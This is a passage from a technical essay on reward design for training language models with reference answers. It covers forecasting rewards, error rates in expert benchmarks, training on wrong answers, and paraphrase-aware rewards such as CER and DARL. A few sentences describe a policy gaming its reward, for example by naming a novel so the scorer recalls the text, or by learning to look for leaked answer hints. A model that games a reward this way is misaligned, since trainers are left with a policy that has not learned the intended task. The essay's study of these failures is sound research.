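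References are scarce for other tasks. New research has none until someone has done it, and much professional work is private. The legal tasks in JudgmentBench come from 100 that the legal AI company Harvey had kept private, and the release made 30 of them public. Patwardhan and colleagues could pay experts directly, but they left out work that requires extensive tacit knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication between people, and much office work requires at least one of these.

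Long agent tasks, in which a model takes many actions to reach a goal, can also lack references because the finished product may be public when the steps that led to it are not. A software project's history, for example, contains the changes its developers kept but not most of the searches and failed commands along the way. A record of these steps can be very valuable. In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) rewarded partial progress using a single reference trajectory per task. On extremely hard mathematics problems, this produced improvement where rewarding only the final answer produced none. Even one trajectory, however, requires someone to have completed the task and recorded how.

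The two claims are compatible because there are many reference documents, but they cover few kinds of work. References are scarcest where people most need help with oversight. They may be most useful for work that people do well and publish but that models still do badly, which was true of novels when Gurung and Lapata ran their experiment.

### Letting the world write the answer

Forecasting avoids the need for an expert author. The policy reads information from before a cutoff date, reasons about it, and states a probability $p$ that some event will happen. Once the outcome is known, $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and the reward can be the *log score*:

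$$R=y\log p+(1-y)\log(1-p)$$

This is the log-probability that the policy's forecast gave to what happened. It is a log-probability reward with the outcome as the reference, except that the policy writes the probability as a number, so the program doesn't need to read it from a scorer. The reward has no SFT part, because the policy can change it only by changing what it writes.

No author's skill limits this reference. Suppose the evidence justifies a probability of 0.8 for an event, but the best human forecasters say 0.6. If 0.8 is right, the expected reward is

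$$0.8\log p+0.2\log(1-p)$$

which is −0.50 for a forecast of 0.8 and −0.59 for a forecast of 0.6. The policy earns more for being better than the experts. In the terms used earlier, the signal has reach.

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on prediction-market outcomes until it matched or surpassed OpenAI's o1 in accuracy. In a follow-up, *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used the log score above to train Qwen3-32B on 5,120 yes-or-no questions that a program generated from news articles, with forecasts dated July 2024 to January 2025. All test forecasts came later. The table gives results on 293 questions that people wrote for the forecasting site Metaculus. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between $p$ and $y$, and calibration error measures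 how far stated probabilities are from actual frequencies. Lower is better for both.

| Model | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.247 | 0.218 |
| Qwen3-32B, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.229 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.211 | 0.191 |
| Qwen3-32B trained on outcomes | 0.179 | 0.104 |

The trained model beat one seven times its size. But answering 50% to every question scores 0.25, so the untrained model was hardly forecasting at all. Some of the improvement may also come from learning how often such events happen, and the comparison has no baseline that always predicts that frequency.

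Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* (March 2026) describes how the forecasting company Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 resolved questions. On its scale, constant answers of 50% score 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Always answering 18.8%, the rate at which similar events had happened in the previous tournament, would score 22.3. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, marginally above the best general models tested. Training added only 3 points when the model had to work without Mantic's research and forecasting tools, so much of the benefit depended on good information. Mantic rewarded the Brier score because the log score made training less stable. Under the log score, the penalty for a confident mistake can be several nats, whereas the Brier score can never exceed 1.

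An uncapped reference doesn't guarantee a superhuman forecaster. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained a 35-billion-parameter model on 2,113 resolved questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, and let it search for evidence during training. Without seeing market prices, it had a Brier score of 0.254 (lower is better), compared with 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5. Both scores are slightly worse than always forecasting 50%. The test questions were chosen because traders had not settled on an answer, and the market prices scored 0.189. When models could see the prices, they scored between 0.186 and 0.215, and none reliably beat the market.

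#### Delay

Real outcomes can take weeks or months to arrive. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided a long wait by asking only about the next day. Each evening the models forecast up to 500 events, and the following evening a program looked up the results and updated the models. Accuracy generally improved over eight days of training. Next-day questions can cover tomorrow's temperature in Dallas, but not whether a policy reduces poverty.

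Most other teams train on events that have already happened but are too recent for the model to know about. That removes the wait, but it limits them to events between the end of the model's training data and the present. To train on ten-year outcomes this way, they would need a model that knew nothing of the past ten years.

#### Chance

An outcome is one draw from a range of possibilities. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and two traces end in forecasts of 0.7 and 0.4. In the 30% of cases where the event does not happen, the log scores are −1.20 and −0.51, and the update favors the worse forecast. Comparing traces within a group doesn't help, because they all share the same outcome, so the errors cancel only over many questions.

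A forecast can also be right by chance despite bad reasoning. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 attempts by advanced models at 30 live Polymarket questions. Attempts with errors in their research or reasoning predicted the right outcome about as often as attempts without. Chai and colleagues therefore stopped using outcomes as the reward and had a model judge score the process, so the reward again depends on a judge.

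Chandak and colleagues made lucky guesses less likely by asking for names and places, which are harder to guess than yes-or-no answers. They then needed a model to decide whether the policy's wording matched the true answer. A likelihood reward could avoid that step by scoring the true answer directly.

Market prices could also replace outcomes as references. They are much less noisy, and Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, measured forecasting performance by closeness to them. But a policy trained to match prices would learn to agree with the traders, so human judgment would again limit it.

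#### Questions that never resolve

Han and colleagues discarded an average of 35.65% of their questions because no answer could be retrieved at the scheduled time. Sources had published late, or events had been postponed or cancelled. Chandak and colleagues' program generated 744,963 candidate questions from 248,321 articles and kept 52,183. It rejected 60% at the first check, most often because the article did not clearly establish the answer. In *Future-as-Label*, a frozen Gemini 2.5 Flash used later news to determine what had happened, and the dataset excluded unclear cases. This model is also a judge, but it was not given the policy's forecasts.

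These filters favor events that end in a clear public announcement. They also can't supply answers to counterfactual questions, such as what would have happened under a different policy. An outcome can serve as a reference for a prediction, but not for a piece of work. Yang, Chen and colleagues point out that a strong legal brief can lose because the facts are bad, so rewarding briefs for winning would partly reward lawyers for having easy cases.

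### References the model already knows

Most free references come from public text, which language models also train on. If the scorer has memorized a reference completely, it gives the text a high probability after any trace, and the policy learns almost nothing. Partial memorization is more harmful. If naming a novel in the trace helps the scorer recall enough of the next chapter to raise its log-probability by one nat per token, the gain over 2,000 tokens is 2,000 nats, compared with about 40 for a plan that earns VR-CLI's full reward. The log-probability reward would then teach the policy to identify books instead of planning chapters.

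Subtracting the no-trace score doesn't correct for memorized references, because the memorized text may become likely only once the trace supplies a cue. Holding out data doesn't solve the problem either. Cai and colleagues randomly reserved 256 poems for testing, but both those poems and the training poems could have been in the original model's pretraining data from the web. Gurung and Lapata took a better precaution by choosing recent novels.

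With forecasts, the answer can also leak through the question or a search result. Afifi and colleagues blocked prediction-market sites, removed material dated after the cutoff, and had a small Claude model look for remaining leaks. When Chandak and colleagues tested leaving leaked answers in their generated questions, training made the model worse at forecasting, possibly because it learned to look for hints. They also note that a fixed set of forecasting questions becomes less useful as new models are trained on data covering the same events. The same should apply to novels, so a trainer who moves to a newer model may need newer books.

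## What happens when references are wrong or not the only good answer

Training on a reference-likelihood reward assumes that each reference is the answer to aim for. That assumption can fail in three ways. An author may make a *random error*, such as dropping a minus sign, that other authors would not repeat. Many authors may make the same mistake, a *shared error*, perhaps because they learned it from the same textbook. Or the reference may be correct but only one of many good answers, and the reward then gives the others little or no credit.

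These faults have different effects because training averages over thousands of references. Random errors point in different directions and tend to cancel, while shared errors add up. When several answers are good, the policy learns to prefer whichever one the authors happened to write. (References that are correct but mediocre belong to the question of whether a model can surpass its authors.)

### When authors disagree

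Suppose many authors have answered questions that the policy cannot tell apart. Of these authors, 60% write A, which is correct, and 40% write B. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy gives A after its trace, with the rest going to B. The expected log-probability reward is

$$0.6\log p+0.4\log(1-p)$$

which peaks at $p=0.6$, where it equals −0.67. The best policy under this reward answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, so it reproduces the authors' mistakes at the rate they made them. It also learns to avoid traces that settle the question. A trace that leaves the policy 99% sure of A earns only −1.85 on average, because the reference is B in 40% of cases and each of those costs 4.6 nats. JEPO is more forgiving because it averages the reference's probability over several traces before taking the logarithm. Individual traces can then commit to A or B as long as the mix is right.

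The expected probability reward is

$$0.6p+0.4(1-p)=0.4+0.2p$$

which keeps rising until $p=1$. The best policy always answers A. It earns 0.6 on average, compared with 0.52 for a policy that answers A 60% of the time. In effect, the probability reward takes a majority vote among the authors.

Now suppose B is a shared error that appears in 60% of the references. The log-probability reward leads to a policy that answers B 60% of the time. The probability reward acts like a majority vote and leads to a policy that always answers B, which makes the error more common than it is in the references.

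When errors are random, the correct answer can be the most common one even if most references are wrong, because random errors seldom agree with each other. Suppose 30% of authors write the correct answer, A, and the other 70% divide equally among ten wrong answers, so that each wrong answer gets 7%. The probability reward still leads to a policy that always answers A. The log-probability reward leads to a policy that answers A only 30% of the time, but A is still its most probable answer, so a user can get A by always taking the top choice. This doesn't work for a shared error, because the top choice is then the wrong answer, B.

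If A and B are both good, such as two valid proofs of a theorem, the log-probability reward works better because it keeps both answers in the proportions authors wrote them, while the probability reward eliminates B. Which reward is better therefore depends on why the authors disagree, and a trainer can't learn that from the references alone. For long references, the log-probability reward is close to the only option, since models learned nothing about proofs from the probability reward.

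The example is simpler than real training because real datasets usually contain only one reference per question. Any vote among references therefore happens across similar questions and depends on how the policy generalizes between them. If a question's reference is wrong, a policy that sees that question many times can also learn the wrong answer.

### How often expert answers are wrong

Recent audits have found many faults in answers that experts wrote and other experts reviewed. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, rechecked Humanity's Last Exam, a test with expert-written questions from many fields. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a major correction in June 2026 to FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems maintained by the research group Epoch AI. The benchmark catalogue LabIndex gives an estimate for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions,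 and attributes it to Epoch AI. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, corrected part of BIRD, a dataset for turning ordinary English questions into database queries (Text2SQL).

| Answer set | Items | Items with a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 1,143 repaired (46%) and 689 unresolved (28%) |
| FrontierMath | 350 | 147 repaired or removed (42%) |
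| GPQA Diamond | 198 | About 8% (an estimate) |
| BIRD, sample of training questions | 600 | 372 repaired (62%) |

These figures count faulty questions as well as faulty answers, so they overstate how often the reference itself is wrong. Zhai and colleagues were also deliberately strict. They passed a question unchanged only if both its wording and its answer seemed sound, and they left it unresolved if settling it would need a specialist they did not have. The figures therefore do not show that three-quarters of the exam is wrong. Faulty questions can still harm training, because a policy that learns to produce the "right" answer to a question with a missing assumption is learning to guess what the question's author had in mind.

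Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the corrected version of Humanity's Last Exam than on the original, and 30 to 40 points higher on the items whose original question or answer was wrong. Many of the answers originally marked wrong were apparently closer to the truth than the reference, and a reward based on the original answers would have trained models not to give them. The true gain may be somewhat smaller, since Zhai and colleagues used models to help find and fix the errors, which could favor the answers models tend to give.

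FrontierMath's history suggests that expert review can miss many errors. When Epoch AI first had a random subsample of problems reviewed a second time, about 1 in 20 needed correction. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of problems, and the June correction affected 42%. The three reviews may have counted errors differently, but the gap is large. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, so thorough checks are expensive and reviewers are tempted to do superficial ones.

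Both these audits relied partly on models, which are good at finding places where their answer differs from the reference. If the models make the same mistake as the reference's author, there is no difference to find. So the audits probably undercount shared errors, which are the ones that averaging over references cannot remove.

Three of the four sets in the table are tests, which usually get more scrutiny than training data. Gupta and Joshi mention similar errors in other datasets, including wrong references for 11% of the programming problems in HumanEval and errors in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a dataset of individually graded steps from mathematical solutions.

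### Training on wrong answers

How much these errors matter depends on what training does with them. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out a theory for GRPO with an unreliable verifier that accepts a share $t$ of correct answers and a share $f$ of wrong ones. Let $J=t-f$, and let $p$ now be the probability that the policy gives a wrong answer. Then over training time $\tau$,

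$$\frac{dp}{d\tau}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ decides the direction. If the verifier accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, wrong answers eventually die out, however noisy the verifier is. If $J$ is zero, nothing improves. If it is negative, wrong answers take over. Rad and colleagues found the predicted boundary at $J=0$ when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python code with artificial noise in the reward.

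The theory fits the example of the disagreeing authors. A strict verifier that uses their answers as its key accepts A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, so $J$ is 0.2 and the policy ends up always answering A. If 60% of the authors instead share the error B, $J$ is −0.2 and the policy ends up always answering B. The probability reward has the same expected value as this verifier, so it leads to the same two outcomes.

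Noise that only slows learning can still worsen the result of a training run with a fixed budget. With a perfect verifier, $p$ eventually falls in proportion to $1/\tau^2$, so reducing it tenfold takes about three times as long. With a verifier that sometimes rejects correct answers, $p$ falls in proportion to $1/\tau$, so the same reduction takes ten times as long, and the run may stop well before then.

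#### A test with answers that are really wrong

Some earlier experiments had made noise in the training answers look almost harmless. In one, a model trained on supposedly 100% incorrect answers came within 5% of the accuracy of the same model trained on correct ones. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of the supposedly incorrect answers and found that 8 were correct, so the experiment had not tested training on only incorrect answers. Some of the problems had several valid answers but the answer key listed only one, and in other cases the checker had failed to recognize an equivalent form of the listed answer.

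To build a dataset of answers that were actually wrong, they had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, then used a rule-based checker and a model judge to remove any supposedly incorrect answer that matched a valid one. This removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems. They then checked 100 of the judge's verdicts by hand and found no errors.

They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these answers with GRPO. Compared with training on correct answers, accuracy was 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, and 10.0 and 8.5 points lower on problems from two competitions, AIME and AMC. The model did no better than one rewarded only for putting an answer in a box. When wrong answers were mixed with correct ones, accuracy fell in proportion to the share of wrong answers, from an average loss of 1.5 points when 10% were wrong to 9.8 points when all were.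 Training on random whole numbers was much worse and left the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below where it had started.

The wrong answers in the main experiment came from the same model before training, so the policy easily found them again. Its average reward was 149% higher than with correct answers, and it stopped exploring alternatives sooner. Given several attempts at each problem, it solved fewer problems than the untrained model. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop. The same loop should occur whenever human-written references contain a mistake that the model is already inclined to make.

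Real mistakes were at least as harmful. Zhu and Kang trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on either the 600 original BIRD questions or the corrected versions, and tested them on a separately corrected test set. The models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original questions. Training methods designed to handle noise did not solve the problem in either domain. In the mathematics experiments, one of these methods did not reliably beat ordinary GRPO even when Zhu and Kang gave it the true error rate.

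#### Does this contradict the theory?

Gupta and Joshi argue that the optimistic and pessimistic findings concern different kinds of noise. Experiments that found robustness mostly flipped rewards at random, whereas Zhu and Kang used wrong answers that followed the model's own tendencies.

The theory helps explain why the kind of noise matters. If 90% of references are right, $J$ is well above zero on average over the dataset. But $J$ is negative for a question with a wrong reference, because a strict verifier rejects every correct answer and accepts one particular wrong answer. The policy learns to answer that question correctly only if what it learns from other questions outweighs what it learns from that one. This is likely if the wrong reference is an isolated error, and much less likely if the references for every question on the topic contain the same misconception.

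The two sides also measured similar damage, despite their different conclusions. Reversing rewards on 40% of questions lowered the MATH-500 score by about 4 points, and in Zhu and Kang's experiment, making half the answers wrong lowered it by a little over 3. The models and methods differed, so the similarity may be partly luck, but it is hard to argue that one result shows training is robust to errors and the other shows that errors are destructive. Zhu and Kang's results for fully wrong answers and for BIRD support their title better.

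#### What to expect from likelihood rewards

All of these experiments used a checker to compare the policy's answer with the reference. Gupta and Joshi's review of likelihood rewards reports no experiment with deliberately corrupted references, so we can only infer how such references affect these rewards. Published results may also make the rewards look less sensitive to bad references than they are, since Zhou and colleagues filtered noisy items out of their training data before testing VeriFree.

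As in the example of the disagreeing authors, the probability reward should behave much like a strict checker. The log-probability reward is probably more vulnerable to strange errors. Suppose a reference contains a misprint that the policy would never produce. A checker would give every attempt zero, so there would be no update. But the scorer still assigns the misprint some probability, perhaps $10^{-6}$ after one trace and $10^{-5}$ after another. Under the log-probability reward, those traces differ by 2.3 nats, as much as if the probabilities had been 0.09 and 0.9, so the policy would learn from the misprint as strongly as from a correct answer. The SFT part of the gradient would also directly train the policy to write the misprint. Under the probability reward, the traces differ by only 0.000009, which hardly matters unless the training method divides by the group's standard deviation,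 as GRPO does.

An error may do less harm in a long reference. If one line of a 500-token proof is wrong, most of the other tokens can still provide a useful signal, although some later lines will follow from the mistake. A checker that uses only the final answer lacks this advantage. These predictions would be fairly easy to test by training with both likelihood rewards on Zhu and Kang's problems, once with the correct answers and once with the wrong ones.

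### When the reference is one good answer among many

A perfectly correct reference can still mislead the policy. Consider the question "Is quantum physics deterministic?", which Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, use as an example. The reference is "No", but "Quantum physics is not deterministic" is just as good. Suppose the policy writes three traces, with these invented probabilities for three possible answers:

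| Trace | "No" | "Quantum physics is not deterministic" | "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, leads to a short answer | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Correct, leads to a full sentence | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Wrong, after some hesitation | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

The first column determines the reward, so the wrong trace scores twice as much as the correct trace that leads to a full sentence. It still scores higher after taking logarithms. The reward penalizes the reasoning that led to the paraphrase rather than the paraphrase itself.

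With proofs, the same problem affects substance as well as wording. If the reference uses induction, a flawed induction plan may well make the reference's opening lines more probable than a valid plan for a proof by contradiction does. Because the scorer sees the reference's earlier tokens, most of the penalty for choosing another method should fall on the few tokens that first reveal the reference's method. The penalty can still be large. If the valid plan reduces the probability of the word "induction" from 0.5 to 0.005, that word alone lowers the reference's log-likelihood by 4.6 nats.

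Even a verifier that accepts every correct answer may not preserve variety. In Rad and colleagues' theory, when several answers are correct, the one most probable at the start eventually displaces the others. The policy still ends up with the correct answer it was already most likely to give, whereas training on a single reference pushes it toward the reference answer even if its own was fine.

#### Adding equivalent answers

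Giving the policy more than one reference is the obvious remedy, but it improved results only slightly on four mathematics tests when Zhou and colleagues tried it with VeriFree. They sampled answers to about 12,000 mathematics problems from an 8-billion-parameter model and used a rule-based checker to keep those equivalent to the reference. They then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model separately on the original and enlarged datasets.

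This is mildly reassuring about short mathematical answers such as 8/5, which can be written in only a limited number of ways, but it is little evidence about essays or proofs. Finding the equivalent answers also required a verifier, so the remedy is easiest to apply to tasks that have verifiers, where it is least needed.

#### A bonus for departing from the reference

*DARL* tries to make room for other answers without finding them first. It starts from the mean token probability of the reference, $r(a^\star)$, and compares it with the mean token probability of the policy's own answer, $r(a)$, after the same trace. If the policy's answer is slightly less probable than the reference, the policy earns a small bonus:

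$$R=(1-\beta)\,r(a^\star)+\beta\,\Delta\,\mathbf{1}\!\left[\Delta\le \frac{r(a^\star)}{\gamma}\right],\qquad \Delta=\max\left(r(a^\star)-r(a),\,0\right)$$

The idea is that two answers probably mean the same thing if both are probable after the same reasoning. That is plausible for paraphrases, but a wrong answer can also earn the bonus. If, after a trace, the policy gives the correct answer, 14, a probability of 0.50 and gives 13 a probability of 0.46, the gap is small enough for 13 to earn it.

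The *DARL* model averaged 46.5 on seven tests of logic, programming and writing, compared with 37.0 for RLPR. Its lead on six reasoning tests was 1.3 points, almost all of which came from AIME 2024, a short competition exam.

Most of the larger lead does not seem to come from the bonus. With the default settings ($\beta=0.01$ and $\gamma=10$), the bonus can never exceed a thousandth of $r(a^\star)$. It can matter when the traces in a group have nearly equal rewards, since GRPO magnifies small differences, but otherwise it should have little effect. The paper reports a run without the bonus on three of the seven tests. On those three, RLPR averaged 52.8, the run without the bonus 59.2, and the full method 62.6, so about two-thirds of the lead over RLPR must come from something else. Adding the bonus to VeriFree raised its average across all seven tests by 1.2 points, which is more in line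 with a modest effect.

The best evidence for the bonus comes from the writing test, where many answers are acceptable. A 7-billion-parameter judge model gave 67.5 to both RLPR and the run without the bonus, and 70.9 to the run with it. More direct evidence comes from a check in which a model paraphrased the reference answers. The trained *DARL* policy gave these paraphrases higher probability than RLPR's policy did.

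#### Scoring answers by the company they keep

Xiao and colleagues change what the program scores. Their Conditional Expectation Reward (CER) gives credit to the policy's answer $a$ if the traces that make it probable also make the reference probable. With $M$ traces for the same question, the reward is

$$R(a)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{M}\pi(a\mid x,z_j)\,\pi(a^\star\mid x,z_j)}{\sum_{j=1}^{M}\pi(a\mid x,z_j)}$$

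This is an average of the reference's probability over all the traces, weighted by how strongly each trace leads to $a$. In the example about quantum physics, the full sentence earns

$$\frac{0.40\times0.50+0.90\times0.05+0.05\times0.10}{0.40+0.90+0.05}\approx 0.19$$

The same calculation gives 0.40 for "No" and 0.10 for "Yes". The correct paraphrase now ranks above the wrong answer, without any rule equating "No" with the full sentence, because the first trace makes both phrasings likely.

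Xiao and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen3 on either general questions or mathematics and averaged accuracy over six tests. CER's average was higher than VeriFree's in all four cases:

| Reward | General, 4B | General, 8B | Mathematics, 4B | Mathematics, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 30.8 | 38.9 | 30.8 | 38.9 |
| Exact match | 46.5 | 49.5 | 40.5 | 44.7 |
| VeriFree | 44.9 | 48.4 | 45.5 | 48.5 |
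| Rule verifier | 47.6 | 51.7 | 47.7 | 51.1 |
| Model verifier | 47.7 | 51.8 | 45.7 | 50.3 |
| CER | 48.7 | 52.3 | 47.6 | 50.8 |
| Rule verifier and CER together | 49.0 | 52.5 | 48.2 | 51.4 |

CER's advantage over VeriFree was nearly 4 points on general questions and a little over 2 on mathematics, which fits the idea that paraphrases are a bigger problem outside mathematics. Its advantage over the verifiers on general questions was about a point or less.

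VeriFree scored about 3 points below the model verifier on general questions here, although Zhou and colleagues found the two roughly equal. This may be because Zhou and colleagues kept only references shorter than seven tokens, while Xiao and colleagues selected questions by subject and difficulty. Some of CER's advantage may therefore come from handling longer answers better.

Another comparison supports the method more directly. With one trace in the formula, CER reduces to the probability of the reference after that trace. Increasing the number of traces from 1 to 16 raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average from 46.4 to 48.7 and training time from 47 hours to 67.

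CER also rewards some wrong answers. Xiao and colleagues describe a counting problem whose answer is 14. During training, 14 received a reward of 0.752, 13 received 0.313, and 94 received almost nothing. They attribute the reward for 13 to its being numerically close to 14. But the formula doesn't measure numerical distance, so the reason must be that some traces made both answers likely, as one would expect when it is easy to miscount by one. CER measures how readily the policy confuses an answer with the reference, so it rewards common mistakes as well as good paraphrases. This may be why adding a rule verifier helped in mathematics.

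#### Why long answers remain a problem

As answers get longer, CER gets closer to the probability reward. Suppose the policy writes a 500-token proof after one trace, and each token's log-probability would have been 0.1 nats lower after any other trace. The whole proof is then $e^{50}$ times more probable after that trace than after any other, so the other traces have practically no weight in the average. CER is then practically equal to the probability of the reference after the policy's own trace, which for a proof is too small to train on.

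These remedies also give little credit to an answer that uses a different method from the reference. CER can recognize a paraphrase because the same reasoning trace could have led to either wording. But a plan for a proof by contradiction seldom leads to a proof by induction, so CER gives little credit to one when the reference is the other. *DARL*'s bonus depends on the reference being probable, which it won't be after a plan for a different method.

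For proofs and stories, the remaining options are simpler. A trainer can collect several references that use different methods and reward a trace for making any of them more probable, or write prompts specific enough to rule out most alternatives. If a prompt specifies proof by induction, it is fair to penalize a valid proof by contradiction, but the policy no longer learns to choose the proof method, which was part of what it was meant to learn.

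## Whether the model can surpass the authors of its references

Suppose the policy finds a better answer than the reference, such as a two-line symmetry argument where the reference proof takes three pages of algebra. The reference is correct, so nobody would remove it from the dataset, but the trainer would want the policy to give the better answer instead. The signal's reach, meaning its ability to work when the model is better than its overseers, depends on whether a reference-likelihood reward allows this.

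### The ceiling argument

There is a short argument that it doesn't:

1. The reward is highest when the reference is certain. The log-probability reward peaks at 0 and the probability reward at 1, both when $\pi(a^\star\mid x,z)=1$.
2. A better answer is a different text. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so the reference can't have any probability that a trace gives to the better answer.
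3. Training makes the traces with higher rewards more probable.

Training therefore favors a trace that leads to the author's answer over one that leads to a better answer, and the policy with the highest possible reward always writes what the author wrote.

Tang and colleagues prove a lemma that supports this conclusion. An exact-match verifier pays, on average over traces, $\pi_\theta(a^\star\mid x)$. Maximum likelihood, the principle behind SFT, maximizes the logarithm of the same quantity. The logarithm always rises when its argument does, so any policy that maximizes one also maximizes the other. For a single prompt with a single reference, exact matching, likelihood rewards and plain imitation all have the same best policy, which reproduces the reference every time. (The optima can differ when authors disagree, as in the earlier example with the 60:40 split.)

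So the ceiling comes from the reference, not from the use of likelihoods. Any verifier that compares answers with a key has the same ceiling. A unit test or a proof checker doesn't, because it can accept a solution that nobody has written before. The ceiling is harmless for questions like the earlier chemistry one, where no answer improves on "hydrogen", but it matters for work that can always be better, such as proofs, plans and stories.

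#### A better trace that loses

Suppose the policy writes two traces. The one that finds the symmetry argument gives the reference a probability of 0.05, and a mediocre one that starts on the algebra gives it 0.40. (Real proofs have far smaller probabilities, but the log-probability reward depends only on their ratio.)

| Trace | Probability of the reference | Log reward | After subtracting the mean |
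|---|---|---|---|
| Leads to the better answer | 0.05 | −3.00 | −1.04 |
| Mediocre | 0.40 | −0.92 | +1.04 |

The update makes the better trace less probable. The probability reward has the same effect, with −0.18 and +0.18 in the last column.

How far this goes depends on what holds the policy back. Trainers often subtract a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting from the original model. If the original model writes trace $z$ with probability $q_0(z)$ and the scorer stays fixed, the log-probability reward is highest on average when the policy writes it with probability

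$$q(z)\propto q_0(z)\,\pi(a^\star\mid x,z)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta=1$, this is Bayes' rule, and the policy ends up reasoning in whatever way best explains what the author wrote. If the two traces were equally common at first, the mediocre one becomes eight times as common as the better one. Tang and colleagues set $\beta$ at 0.001, which raises the factor from 8 to $8^{1000}$. They also rescale and clip the rewards, and training runs stop long before this point, but such a weak penalty does almost nothing to keep the better trace from becoming rare.

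#### How the signal fades

The argument describes where training would end, and a policy far below its authors' level can still improve a great deal on the way. A simple model shows what happens in between. Suppose each attempt has a quality $q$, the reference has quality $q_H$, and the reward depends only on how close the two are, as in the earlier example of the model essay. The reward then prefers the better of two attempts exactly when their average quality is below $q_H$. If the policy's attempts follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the accuracy of the signal is

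$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{2}\,(q_H-\mu)}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(s)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $s$.

| Policy's average attempt | Pairs the reward ranks correctly |
|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation below the reference | 92% |
| Half a standard deviation below | 76% |
| Equal to the reference | 50% |
| Half a standard deviation above | 24% |
| 1 standard deviation above | 8% |

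In this model, the reward signal weakens well before the policy becomes as good as the reference authors. When the two are equally good, the signal is no better than a coin flip, and once the policy is better, the signal pushes it back toward their level. Real rewards also depend on wording and method, so their accuracy should start lower and fall less neatly.

In published experiments with long references, the reward ended well below its maximum and could still have risen. After Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained a Llama model on proofs, its perplexity on unseen references was still 3.04, where 1 would mean certainty. Gurung and Lapata's trained plans lowered the perplexity of the published chapter by an average that ranged from 0.6% for historical fiction to 1.7% for science fiction. These figures don't show how close the models came to the references in quality, because a policy could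 write equally well without coming close to reproducing their sentences.

### Pooling many authors

The argument covers one author and one answer, but a real dataset has thousands of authors, and a model that combines them can outperform each of them. In the best-known demonstration, *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2024) trained language models on chess games between weak players. When the models nearly always chose their most probable move, those trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 played better than any player in their training data. A model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not, and the paper suggests this was because its data were less varied.

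This works because weak players blunder in different ways, so the most common move in a position is often better than a typical player's move. Suppose a proof or an essay also involves many decisions, say 20 independent ones, and each author makes each decision well 80% of the time. An author gets all 20 right only about 1% of the time. If the good choice is always the most common one, a policy that takes the most common choice gets all 20 right every time. The result is better than nearly anything in the dataset, even though each individual choice in it is one most authors would have made.

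Likelihood-trained models gain from choosing the most probable answer. Kwiatkowski and colleagues tested their models on MATH both by sampling answers from the model's probabilities and by taking the most probable token at each step.

| Training signal | Llama, sampled | Llama, most probable | Qwen, sampled | Qwen, most probable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, no trace | 10.0% | 14.4% | 12.0% | 18.3% |
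| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 41.4% | 42.7% | 55.4% | 55.9% |
| Probability reward | 41.4% | 44.2% | 53.3% | 56.5% |
| Log-probability reward | 34.7% | 43.3% | 44.2% | 56.8% |

The log-probability reward gains 9 to 13 points from this choice, while ordinary reinforcement learning gains about 1. That fits the earlier finding that the log-probability reward preserves a mixture of answers, while the probability reward moves toward the most common one. The experiment shows only that a policy trained this way can contain better answers than it usually gives. It doesn't show a model surpassing its references, because the vote is among the policy's own guesses, not among human authors, and the answer key sets the maximum score.

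Pooling corrects slips, but it can't supply an idea that most authors lack. If one mathematician in twenty would notice the symmetry, a policy that takes the most common approach will always do the algebra. The log-probability reward would at least keep the better proof at around 5%, but then the user has to recognize it. (Mistakes that most authors share also win the vote, as described earlier.)

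*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes another way for a group to beat its members, called skill selection. Different experts know different subjects, and a model trained on all of them can answer each question like the expert who knows that subject. For references from a large question-and-answer site, skill selection probably matters more than voting, because no single contributor could match the breadth of the resulting policy. On any one question, though, the policy is still imitating someone, so it can't do better than the best specialist.

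Neither mechanism helps much with novels. Thousands of chess games pass through the same opening positions, so there are many moves to pool. No two novels share their first fourteen chapters, so there is only one fifteenth chapter to learn from in each case.

### When a frozen model writes the answer

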